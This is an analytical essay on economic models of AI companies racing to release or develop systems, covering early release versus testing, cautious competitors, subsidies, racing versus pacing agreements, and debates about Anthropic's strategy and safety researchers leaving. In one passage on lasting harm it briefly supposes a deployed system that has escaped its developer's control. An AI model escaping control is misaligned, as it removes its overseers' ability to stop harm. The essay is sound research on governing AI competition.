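| Early firm's share, k | Both release early | It releases early, rival waits | It waits, rival releases early | Both wait | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.44 | Both release early |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.384 | 0.296 | 0.44 | Both release early or both wait |
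| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.312 | 0.368 | 0.44 | Both wait |

When k is 0.8, a firm whose rival waits earns 0.456 if it releases early and 0.44 if it waits. A firm whose rival releases early earns 0.34 if it also releases early and 0.224 if it waits. A firm earns more by releasing early in both cases, so both firms do it, and each earns 0.1 less than if both had waited. This race to the bottom also raises each firm's risk of an own-system catastrophe from zero to 20% and the risk of an industry catastrophe from zero to 28%.

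When k is 0.7, each firm wants to do whatever it expects its rival to do. If each expects the other to release, both release, although both would be better off waiting. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the "fear of missing out". A firm that knew its rival would refuse to release early would wait too. When k is 0.6, the advantage of going first is too small to justify the risk, so both firms wait whatever they expect the other to do.

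The rule behind the table compares the first-period loss with the gain from pre-empting the rival:

Ep = δ × Pr(both safe) × (k − 1/2)

Only the cases in which both systems are safe count towards this gain. If the rival's system is unsafe, the perfect test keeps it off the market and there is nobody to pre-empt. A firm that gets ahead of a waiting rival raises its later share from 1/2 to k. A firm that matches an early rival raises its share from 1 − k to 1/2, which is the same improvement. But a firm that goes early by itself bears the whole expected loss, |Es|, whereas two early firms bear half each. With perfect testing and Es below zero, there are therefore three possibilities:

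- if Ep is greater than |Es|, both firms release early;
- if Ep is between |Es|/2 and |Es|, both may release early or both may wait;
- if Ep is less than |Es|/2, both wait.

In the example, the race is unavoidable once k passes 0.78, and it cannot happen if k is below 0.64.

The model has no fixed costs, but adding them would not change a return-maximiser's choices unless a firm could run out of money while testing.

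### When tests miss some unsafe systems

Imperfect tests make waiting less valuable. Suppose the test catches 90% of unsafe systems and the rest of the example stays the same. A lone developer would still test first, because that earns 0.7, compared with 0.6 for releasing at once. With two firms, the profit from waiting together falls from 0.44 to 0.36, while releasing early together still earns 0.34. Both firms now release early when k is 0.7. When k is 0.6, they can either both wait or both release early.

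If the test's accuracy falls below about 88%, even two firms that could coordinate would release early, because that would earn them more than waiting. Competition would then no longer be the reason for releasing early, though the firms' behaviour might look the same from outside. When k is 0.8, the firms release early whether the test catches 90% of unsafe systems or all of them, so improving the test does not prevent the race.

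Choi and colleagues treat the accuracy of testing as fixed, but real developers partly determine it by deciding how long testers get. Some testers told Axios that they now have far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If competition shortens testing and makes it less accurate, each firm has less reason to wait, which encourages even earlier releases.

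### Why similar systems make a race more likely

Developers use similar methods, and many AI systems build on a small number of underlying models, so Choi and colleagues expect flaws in one system to appear in others. This gives a developer more reason to pre-empt a rival, because if its own system is safe, the rival's similar system is probably safe too and will compete with it later.

In the example with a perfect test and k = 0.8, the gain from pre-emption is 0.192 if the two firms' risks are independent. That is slightly less than the loss of 0.2 from releasing early alone, so both firms might wait. If the correlation is above about 17%, the gain exceeds the loss and both firms release early. At a correlation of 50%, the gain is 0.216, as in the table.

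Once both firms have released early, similarity makes their systems more likely to fail together but doesn't change the average number that are unsafe. With independent risks, there is a 36% chance that at least one system is unsafe and a 4% chance that both are. With perfectly correlated risks, both figures are 20%. Failing together could be worse than failing separately if, for example, customers rely on one system as a backup for the other.

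### Waiting to learn from the rival's release

Similarity also gives a firm a reason to wait, because it can learn about its own system from what happens to its rival's. With λ = 0.2, L = 5 and ρ = 0.5 again, and a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, a firm puts the chance that its system is unsafe at 5% after a clean test. That chance falls to 2% if its rival has already released safely, and rises to 23% if the rival's system has caused a catastrophe. The firm expects a profit from release only if the chance is below 1/(1 + L), about 17%, so it stays out of the market after a rival's catastrophe.

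A more accurate test can outweigh that warning. If the test catches more than about 87% of unsafe systems, a firm with a clean result releases even after its rival's similar system has caused a catastrophe. This is rational given the numbers, but only if the firm knows how accurate its test is. A firm that overestimates its test's accuracy would disregard the rival's catastrophe, which is the best evidence it has.

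If tests are poor and systems are very similar, each firm may prefer the other to go first. Suppose the systems are perfectly correlated, λ is 0.25, the test catches 70% of unsafe systems and k is 0.6, with L still 5 and δ still 1. If both firms wait, each expects to earn 0.06. If only one releases early, it expects to lose 0.05, while its rival expects to earn 0.30 by watching and then releasing only if all goes well. If both release early, each expects to earn 0.125. Neither firm wants to go first or to join a rival that has, so both wait and expect to earn 0.11 between them, although a single early release would bring them 0.25 in total. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry".

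When the risk λ is slightly lower, at 21%, exactly one firm releases early. If its rival waits, a firm earns 0.21 by releasing early and 0.13 by waiting. If its rival releases early, it earns 0.32 by waiting and learning from that release, and 0.27 by releasing early too. At 19%, both firms release early.

The early release that would raise the firms' joint profit could still be bad for everyone else. In the example with λ = 0.25, the probability of a catastrophe is 25% if one firm releases early and about 13% if both test first. Early release still raises joint profit because the extra sales are worth more to the firms than the extra liability costs. When outsiders are counted, waiting is better if the total harm from a catastrophe is more than about six times what a safe system is worth to the firm and its customers in one period. The kind of catastrophe that worries AI researchers would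 easily exceed that. Choi and colleagues conclude more generally that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count equally, society is best off when neither firm releases early, so each firm's temptation to let the other go first would help protect the public.

A firm may also wait in the hope that its rival will fail, even if it can learn nothing from the failure. If the risks are independent and there is no first-mover advantage, a firm that waits loses no later market share to a rival that releases early, and it has the market to itself if the rival's system proves unsafe.

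Choi and colleagues examine a version of the model in which liability equals one period's profit and both periods count equally. As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the possible problem is first a race to the bottom and then too little early release. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, whether or not they coordinate. A larger first-mover advantage can turn too little early release into a race, but only if the probability is below two-thirds. These thresholds are high because the liability in this version is small. With a larger liability, firms become cautious at much lower levels of risk.

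### What the result depends on

In the model, a developer can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, and the harm then stops. This limits how much a developer can lose by releasing early. If a release were permanent and the developer had to pay for the harm in every period, two firms that released early in the example would each expect to lose 0.1 per period. A firm could do better by testing first and releasing only a safe system, so the race would not happen.

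But the developer may not pay for lasting harm. Harm can last because the developer cannot recall a model once people have copied its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and might be unable to shut down a system that had escaped its control. If the continuing harm fell on outsiders, or if the first payment had already bankrupted the developer, L would stay at 5, the figures in the table would not change, and the firms would still release early when k was 0.8. The irreversibility of a release therefore deters a return-maximising developer only if the developer bears enough of the lasting damage.

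The assumption that two firms on the market each pay half the liability matters almost as much. It makes more sense for harm that grows with the number of users, as harm from bad medical advice might, than for a catastrophe that one copy of a model is enough to cause. Suppose instead that each unsafe system in the example costs its developer the full 5, however many customers it has. If both firms released early, each would expect to lose 0.16. When k is 0.7, both would wait, so the race driven by the fear of missing out would disappear. When k is 0.8, one firm would release early and the other would test first. The chance of an industry catastrophe would fall from 28% in the original race to 20%, still above the zero they could achieve by both waiting.

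The model also assumes that release shows at once whether a system is unsafe, but a real unsafe system might run for months before anything went wrong. If an unsafe system had only a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first period, a system that began with a 20% chance of being unsafe would still have an 11% chance of being unsafe after a period without a catastrophe. Its developer might keep selling it, and a rival might take the lack of a catastrophe as evidence that its own system was safe. A firm that waited would therefore learn less from another firm's early release.

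A firm that waits is also unharmed by its rival's catastrophe and may gain its customers. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses the opposite case, in which a catastrophe hurts both competitors equally and the winner takes almost everything. Waiting then gives a competitor no protection from the other's mistakes, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect its choice between deploying and waiting. In contrast, a higher risk can stop a race in the model of Choi and colleagues. If λ rises from 20% to 25% in the original example, both firms wait even when k is 0.8. A developer's response to greater danger therefore depends on whether it expects to suffer from its rival's failure as well as its own.

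In the basic model, two firms share the profit a single firm would have made, but real rivals usually push prices down, which reduces their total profit. Choi and colleagues find that lower profits make early release less attractive to each firm individually and to the two firms together. In one of the cases they study, however, the firms' joint interest in early release falls faster than each firm's interest in releasing before its rival, so a small fall in profits makes a race to the bottom possible under a wider range of conditions.

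The firms in the model are identical and can only release fully or test privately. A limited release might give a developer some of the information and first-mover advantage at lower risk. Differences in capability could matter too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

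## What happens when one competitor puts safety first?

Choi and colleagues assume that both firms maximise returns. Suppose a more cautious developer replaces one of them. It wants to avoid a catastrophe caused by its own system, so it releases the system only after it has passed a test. The calculation below extends their model to this pair and is not one of their results. It uses the numbers from the earlier example, in which each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe and the test is perfect.

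### A rival that may or may not race

The cautious developer waits whatever its rival does, so only the rival has a decision to make. As before, k is the market share that a firm keeps if it alone releases early and its system proves safe.

| k | Rival's profit if it releases early | Rival's profit if it waits | What the rival does | Cautious developer's profit | Risk of industry catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
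| 0.8 | 0.456 | 0.44 | Releases early | 0.224 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.384 | 0.44 | Waits | 0.44 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.312 | 0.44 | Waits | 0.44 | 0% |

When k is 0.8, the rival earns slightly more by releasing early. The risk from the cautious developer's own system is zero, and the industry risk is 20%, compared with 28% when two return-maximisers race. The cautious developer earns 0.116 less than it would in that race, and the rival earns 0.116 more.

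The fall from 28% to 20% may overstate the benefit to the public. Choi and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to market share, so an unsafe system with half the market does half the harm. In a race, there is a 12% chance that both systems are unsafe and together do the full harm, and a 16% chance that only one is unsafe and does half. The average is 20% of the full harm. If the rival releases alone, there is a 20% chance that its system is unsafe and does the full harm, so the average is the same. Under this assumption, one developer's caution makes catastrophes rarer but larger. If a single copy of an unsafe system could do the full harm, the cautious developer would make the public safer.

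When k is 0.7, one cautious developer can prevent the race driven by the fear of missing out. Its rival knows that it will wait and so waits too, and no unsafe system reaches the market. The same happens for any k between about 0.64 and 0.78. Within that range, each developer earns 0.44, compared with 0.34 in a race, so even a return-maximiser would commit to waiting if it could.

The rival may wait even if it is unsure that the other developer will. When k is 0.7, it waits if it puts the chance that the other developer will wait above 44%. When k is 0.75, it must put that chance at 80% or more.

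Less accurate tests make caution less effective. If the test catches only 90% of unsafe systems, a cautious developer prevents a race when k is between about 0.53 and 0.67. At k = 0.7, the rival now releases early. Even if both developers wait, there is a 4% chance that one of them releases an unsafe system.

When k is 0.8, a promise to wait doesn't stop the rival from releasing early, but a threat to match its release immediately could. If the rival believed the threat, it would wait, because it would earn 0.44 by waiting and only 0.34 by releasing early. A return-maximiser can make the threat believable, since it earns 0.34 by matching and only 0.224 by waiting. The cautious developer can't, because it would have to release an untested system.

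### When the cautious developer cannot cover its costs

If each firm also has a fixed cost of 0.3 and k is 0.8, the cautious developer expects to lose 0.076, while each firm in a race would expect to make 0.04. The cautious developer makes a loss 92% of the time, because it profits only if its own system is safe and its rival's causes a catastrophe. A firm in the race makes a loss only 20% of the time, but it then loses 2.8, compared with at most 0.3 for the cautious developer. Vetter's cautious firm became more likely to fail because its rival produced more, whereas this one suffers because its rival signs up customers first.

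Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI models, described the same pressure at a 2026 summit in Copenhagen. He said that companies that don't do what the others do will disappear, even if people of goodwill lead them (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*).

A developer that has already spent the 0.3 loses less by selling its system than by closing. It is more likely to leave the market when it has to pay for its next model. The effect on the industry's risk then depends on whether another firm replaces it.

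If the cautious developer leaves the market and nobody replaces it, the rival has the market to itself. Before its fixed cost, the rival would earn 0.8 by testing first and 0.6 by releasing at once, so it tests first and the risk falls to zero. It had been releasing early only to get ahead of the cautious developer. If a return-maximiser replaces the cautious developer, both firms release early and the risk returns to 28%. The table compares the cautious developer's choices before it has paid for the next model.

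| Choice when k is 0.8 | Own-system catastrophe | Industry catastrophe | Expected profit after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release early | 20% | 28% | 0.04 |
| Test first | 0% | 20% | −0.076 |
| Leave, and nobody takes its place | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Leave, and a return-maximiser takes its place | 0% | 28% | 0 |

A developer that minimises the risk of catastrophe from its own system is indifferent between testing first and leaving, but it would leave if the test were even slightly flawed. A developer that minimises the risk of catastrophe from any developer's system has to estimate the probability, r, that a return-maximiser would replace it. Leaving produces an average risk of 28% × r, so staying is safer only when r is above about 71%. Even then, the developer needs somebody to cover its expected loss if it is to stay.

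The same arithmetic applies to founding a cautious developer. Suppose a return-maximiser has the market to itself and is testing its system. A cautious newcomer gives it a competitor to pre-empt, and when k is 0.8, the industry's risk rises from zero to 20%, even though the newcomer's own system is perfectly safe. But if a second return-maximiser would have entered in its place, the cautious newcomer lowers the risk from 28% to 20%.

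When k is 0.7, leaving has no safety advantage because the cautious developer's presence already keeps the risk at zero. The developer also earns 0.14 after its fixed cost if it stays. Choosing between staying and leaving is therefore hard only if the first-mover advantage is large.

### The most reckless developer and the number of rivals

In the timing model, a firm that waits is unharmed by its rival's catastrophe. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a catastrophe that hurts everybody. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology, for example how much it lets an AI system do independently. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful but also more dangerous. If the loosest player goes beyond some unknown threshold, a catastrophe costs every player 1. Otherwise, player i wins the contest with probability

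xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

where x is a player's looseness, N is the number of players and α measures how much an advantage in power matters. Winning is worth π to a player and losing is worth nothing. A player with a π of 0.1 would accept roughly one more percentage point of catastrophe risk for ten more points of chance of winning.

A player that is stricter than its loosest rival does not make anyone safer, because the loosest player alone sets the risk. It only gives up some of its chance of winning. It therefore loosens its restrictions until it matches that rival, and all the players end up at the same level. How low this level can be depends only on the most reckless player, the one with the highest π. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the lowest risk at which nobody wants to change is

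P = 1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ))

where π belongs to the most reckless player.

If two players each have a π of 0.01 and α is 3, the risk is 0.7%. Replacing one of them with a player whose π is 0.1 raises the risk to 6.7%. Replacing the other cautious player in the same way leaves the risk at 6.7%, so that player's caution was not reducing it.

This result depends on the players choosing at the same time. In a short extension of Polborn's example, if the cautious player could commit first to a level that carries a 3.3% risk, its reckless rival would choose 4.9% instead of 6.7%, because the rival is already ahead and has less to gain from pulling further away. The cautious player's chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, falls from 50% to 24%. Even with a π of only 0.01, it would accept that lower chance in return for the lower risk. As in the timing model when k is 0.7, its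 caution changes the rival's behaviour only if the rival can count on it.

Polborn also finds that two players are the most dangerous number, provided that nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. With a π of 0.1 and an α of 3, the risk is 6.7% with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. With an α of 30, which means that power matters much more, the figures are 42%, 32% and 21%. The risk falls as players are added because loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins. A single player would have no reason to take any risk, because it would win anyway.

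In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude instead that dividing the same total resources among more competitors makes catastrophe more likely. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. When there are more firms, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is less likely to be safe.

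The two models differ in what developers gain from taking risks. Polborn's players choose how powerful a product to bring to a contest, and the only drawback of restraint is a weaker position in that contest. In the AGI race, developers cannot use the time and money they spend on safety to speed up development, and a careful firm loses the prize if even one rival is faster. The race seems closer to how AI companies develop their systems, while the contest may fit the release decision better, since several companies can sell their systems at once. In both models, a lone developer becomes more dangerous when a second competitor enters.

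Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above this number, because a catastrophe would hurt them whoever caused it. For example, suppose that AGI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and is otherwise worth 10 to the firm that builds it. The winner expects 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while a firm that loses the race expects −15. Each firm would therefore rather win the race than lose it, although all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI.

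Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra money can make AGI safer because they spend enough of it on safety, but when there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. Cutting every developer's access to computing power could therefore increase the risk if only a few developers were left.

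A firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off, according to an account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the researchers work. The timing model gives a similar result when k is 0.7, but not when k is 0.8. At 0.8, the rival hurries to gain a larger share of the later market, and a promise to arrive late makes that share easier to take.

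### Subsidising the cautious developer

A government, an investor or a supplier of computing power could help a cautious developer stay in business. In the example with a fixed cost of 0.3 and k at 0.8, a subsidy of 0.076 would be enough, and the industry's risk would be 20%. Without the subsidy, the risk would be 28% if a return-maximiser took the developer's place and zero if nobody did.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that such help can backfire for another reason. Their players buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning a prize, and safety. The odds that a player's system is safe are

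s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

where Xₛ is the computing power spent on safety and p is the system's performance, which itself grows with the power β of the computing spent on it. (This α measures how well safety improves with computing and has nothing to do with Polborn's.) A is the productivity of safety work. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. Odds of 4, for instance, mean an 80% chance of safety.

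Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. If a player doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or about 0.84. More computing power makes the system less safe, even though the player spends the same fraction on safety. If θ were below 1, doubling both would improve the odds.

A very large subsidy to either player makes a disaster very unlikely. The other player can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety. This assumes the prize is fixed in size. If better performance were valuable even without a competitor, the winner might keep pursuing it.

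With smaller subsidies, the rival's reaction matters more. Jensen and colleagues compare two players that differ only in how much they would lose in a disaster. For many parameter values, it is safer to subsidise the reckless player, which has less to lose, than the safety-minded one. If the safety-minded player gets cheaper computing power, its rival spends less on safety to keep up, and the safety-minded player may be unable to offset the added risk. If the reckless player gets the subsidy, its lead eases the pressure to compete, so it spends more on safety, and the safety-minded player is less willing to cut its own safety spending in response.

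The result also depends on why a player is safety-minded. Jensen and colleagues consider a second kind of safety-minded player, one that believes safety is harder to achieve than its rival thinks. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and the rival is confident enough that safety is easy, subsidising the player that expects it to be hard always reduces the risk. If their beliefs differ less, the subsidy can increase the risk. The rule also fails if every player's system can cause a disaster, because the subsidy doesn't remove the overconfident rival's system.

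Jensen and colleagues solved their model on a computer for many combinations of parameters, so these patterns are not theorems. Their players also want to win, and they point out that a developer that cared only about safety would not respond to competition in the same way. The developer in the timing example is close to that type, because no subsidy or rival can make it release before testing.

Governments could also create a cautious competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can improve welfare in some circumstances, and UChicago Harris explains that a public project could offer a safer route to AGI while encouraging private companies to be more careful. Unlike the cautious developer with a fixed cost of 0.3, a public project could survive without covering its costs from sales. But its entry could also give private firms another competitor to pre-empt, as the cautious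 newcomer's did when k was 0.8.

### Should a cautious developer compete at the frontier?

Former OpenAI employees dissatisfied with that company's approach to safety founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models. Anthropic calls this a calculated bet, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. In the timing example, accepting this argument means putting the probability that a less careful firm would take Anthropic's place well above 71%. The argument is about industry catastrophe, so it would not persuade a developer concerned only about its own systems.

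According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place". OpenAI similarly argued in its charter that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough without the most advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues' model gives this some support if the lead is very large, because a developer that nobody can catch has room to be careful. But in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a leader cut its precautions when it saw a rival close behind.

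OpenAI's charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This would remove a competitor and give OpenAI's resources to the leader, much like a very large subsidy. But a developer would have to agree that its rival was careful enough, and each company that believes it is the most responsible has a reason not to agree.

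*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes supporters of racing as seeing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper disputes their assumption that the other side's behaviour is fixed. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than they seem. Each view fits some cases of the timing model. When k is 0.8, two return-maximisers do face a prisoner's dilemma. When k is 0.7, each races only if it expects the other to, and a careful developer that joins the race gives up the chance to stop it.

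A further objection is that a cautious developer may not stay cautious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Calvin's own list included heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

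How much that change matters depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If it is moderate, Anthropic has given up the kind of promise that could have persuaded a rival to wait. If it is large, rivals would have released early anyway, and the promise would mainly have lost Anthropic customers.

Some of the people closest to these decisions doubt that a company can stay cautious under competition. Choi and colleagues cite the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a former Anthropic safety researcher, who described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that every frontier company spends too little on safety because falling behind would do it too much harm. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the race. *Anthropic researcher resigns,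 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who had stayed at the company publicly endorsed his view that it might be heading for catastrophe.

In October, Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. He accepted that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that each company must win the race because only it can be trusted. Bengio repeated his appeal in November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, after Anthropic's stock market flotation made many of its employees rich. That wealth gives them another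 reason to believe they should stay.

The timing model suggests when he would be right. Suppose that two return-maximising firms lose their best safety researchers, and the accuracy of their tests falls from 100% to 90%. When k is 0.8, the firms release early either way, so the departure does no harm, and helps if it slows development. When k is 0.7, the departure makes a race unavoidable. The model includes testing whether a system is safe but not work that makes it safer, so it probably understates what the researchers contribute by staying.

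Employees face the same choice of aims as the developer they work for. Bengio asks them whether they want to be "part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink". Those who want above all not to contribute to a catastrophe have reason to leave, whoever replaces them. If they want to make a catastrophe less likely, they also have to consider how careful their replacement would be and what else they could do with their time.

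Benton responded by joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Like a public project, LawZero can work on safety without first winning customers. But it may have less influence on the companies than the cautious public competitor in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, because Bengio describes LawZero as running its own race.

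## Can return-maximising rivals slow down when a catastrophe would ruin them all?

In the timing model, a developer that waits loses nothing when its rival's system causes a catastrophe, but a larger catastrophe could end every developer's profits. Each firm's progress would then endanger the others' future income as well as its own, so even a firm that cares only about money would want its rivals to be careful. Economists disagree about whether this shared risk is enough to slow a race.

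### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that maximise their discounted profits. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest possible), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the leading firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard rate of catastrophe that stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

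Until then, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities. The parameter α measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β how fast it shrinks with its rival's. (This β has nothing to do with the accuracy of tests in the timing model.) Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

A racing firm moves at speed 1. A pacing firm moves along the threshold at speed g and creates no risk. If only one firm slows from racing to pacing, the growth rate of its profit falls by (1 − g)α. If both slow down, each firm's growth rate falls by only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress reduces its profit more slowly.

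These two costs are the boundaries between three regions, and Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. The unit can be any length. Fudenberg and Koh's example with these values has a discount rate of 3 per unit, which is 30% a year if the unit is ten years.

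| Effective hazard | As a yearly rate, if the unit is ten years | What two firms starting on the threshold can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 5% | Race, but not pace together permanently |
| 0.5 to 1 | 5% to 10% | Race or pace |
| Above 1 | Above 10% | Pace, but not race whatever happens |

Greater danger therefore encourages restraint, but the firms would accept far more risk than most people would. They would race at a constant hazard of 4% a year, which implies about a 55% chance of a catastrophe within 20 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of society's losses into account.

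Faster safety progress also helps, because it means a firm gives up less growth by pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, the firms can only race when g is 0.5. They can race or pace when g is 0.8, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium when g is 0.9. If the hazard grows during the race, more patient firms are also more willing to pace because they give more weight to later dangers.

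The model requires firms to discount future profits at a higher rate than those profits grow when the firms all race. In the ten-year version of the example, profits grow by 10% a year when they all race, and the discount rate is 30%. An AI industry in its early years could easily grow faster than that.

### Why one firm's slowdown can fail

Between the two boundaries, both firms would prefer pacing together to racing together, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader races at once, its future profits are worth 0.345 for each unit of its current profit rate. If it paces until its rival catches up and both then race, they are worth only 0.340, because the leader has permanently given up its lead for a short period of safety. If both firms instead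 paced once the rival caught up, the leader's future profits would be worth about 0.370.

A firm that is level with a racing rival has even less to gain from slowing down. The more capable firm determines how great the danger is, so the danger would be the same if only the rival raced.

Slowing down is therefore worthwhile for the leader only if the rival's later behaviour depends on it. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can create this link with a simple threat. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either starts racing. The threat is believable in the middle region because racing is the best response to a rival that always races. A safety-first developer that refuses to go above the threshold couldn't make the same threat, just as the cautious developer in the timing model couldn't threaten to match an early release.

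Above the upper boundary, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by pacing briefly even if its rival never slows down, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

This assumes the firms start close to the threshold. If they start above it, their existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the other values stay the same. Two level firms would then pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months if the unit is ten years. A pause of that length would carry about an 11% risk of catastrophe. If safety is further behind, the firms keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started on the threshold.

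Cooperation between firms doesn't always make them safer. Firms that are patient enough can sometimes earn more by taking turns pushing ahead into the dangerous region than by pacing.

### Advances that rivals cannot see

A firm's threat to race deters its rival only if the firm would notice the rival speeding up. AI developers often have more capable models inside the company than on the market, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, and rivals can't see the model until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead once both are racing.

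Pacing can survive a longer delay in detecting a breakaway when the hazard is higher. In the example with a ten-year unit and a constant hazard of 9% a year above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about six years. At 6% a year, the maximum is about ten and a half months. After that long, the breakaway firm's lead raises its profits by about 4.5% compared with a level race, which is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If the hazard is at least 10% a year, pacing survives any delay. Below 5%, pacing is impossible even if rivals detect a breakaway immediately.

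A firm may therefore gain by letting outsiders inspect its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, an evaluation organisation, as a possible inspector.

They also assume that a model creates neither profit nor danger before it is deployed. The assumption about danger is doubtful, since unreleased models have been involved in some of the industry's worst safety incidents. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a firm that advances in secret takes on extra risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive.

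### When a firm can stop only once

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask when firms with such preferences would stop.

In this earlier model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never start again. Only advancing the technology further creates risk, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning money from what they have built.

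If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where the hazard rate first matches the rate at which a firm's profits would grow if it advanced while its rival stood still. Beyond that point, a firm would want to stop if its rival did, so each knows it can stop first without being left behind. Competition also never makes the leading firm stop earlier than it would if its rival had never advanced.

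These limits can be close together, in which case competition makes little difference to when firms stop. In one example, the firms compete on output, as in the Cournot model, and better technology lowers their production costs. A firm whose rival never got started would stop once its costs had fallen by 40%, while two firms that are level with each other would stop by the time their costs had fallen by 44%.

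Coordination is much easier here because stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms in the middle region may race forever even though each sees everything the other does, because slowing down commits neither firm to anything. A permanent stop changes the rival's best response, but it also means that the firms can't resume when safety improves and can't threaten to race later as a way to enforce an earlier stop.

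Racing forever can again become an equilibrium if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Suppose the firms discount at 10% a year, a year of solo progress raises a firm's profit by about 65%, and a year of racing carries a 63% risk of catastrophe. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Ruling it out therefore requires little transparency in this example, though the assumed danger is extreme.

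Distrust is a bigger obstacle to slowing down. Suppose news that a firm has stopped takes two years on average to reach its rival, and each firm also fears that its rival is not rational and will never stop. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, both race until a catastrophe happens. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or never stop. Above 17%, two rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes unlikely as trust improves. When each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

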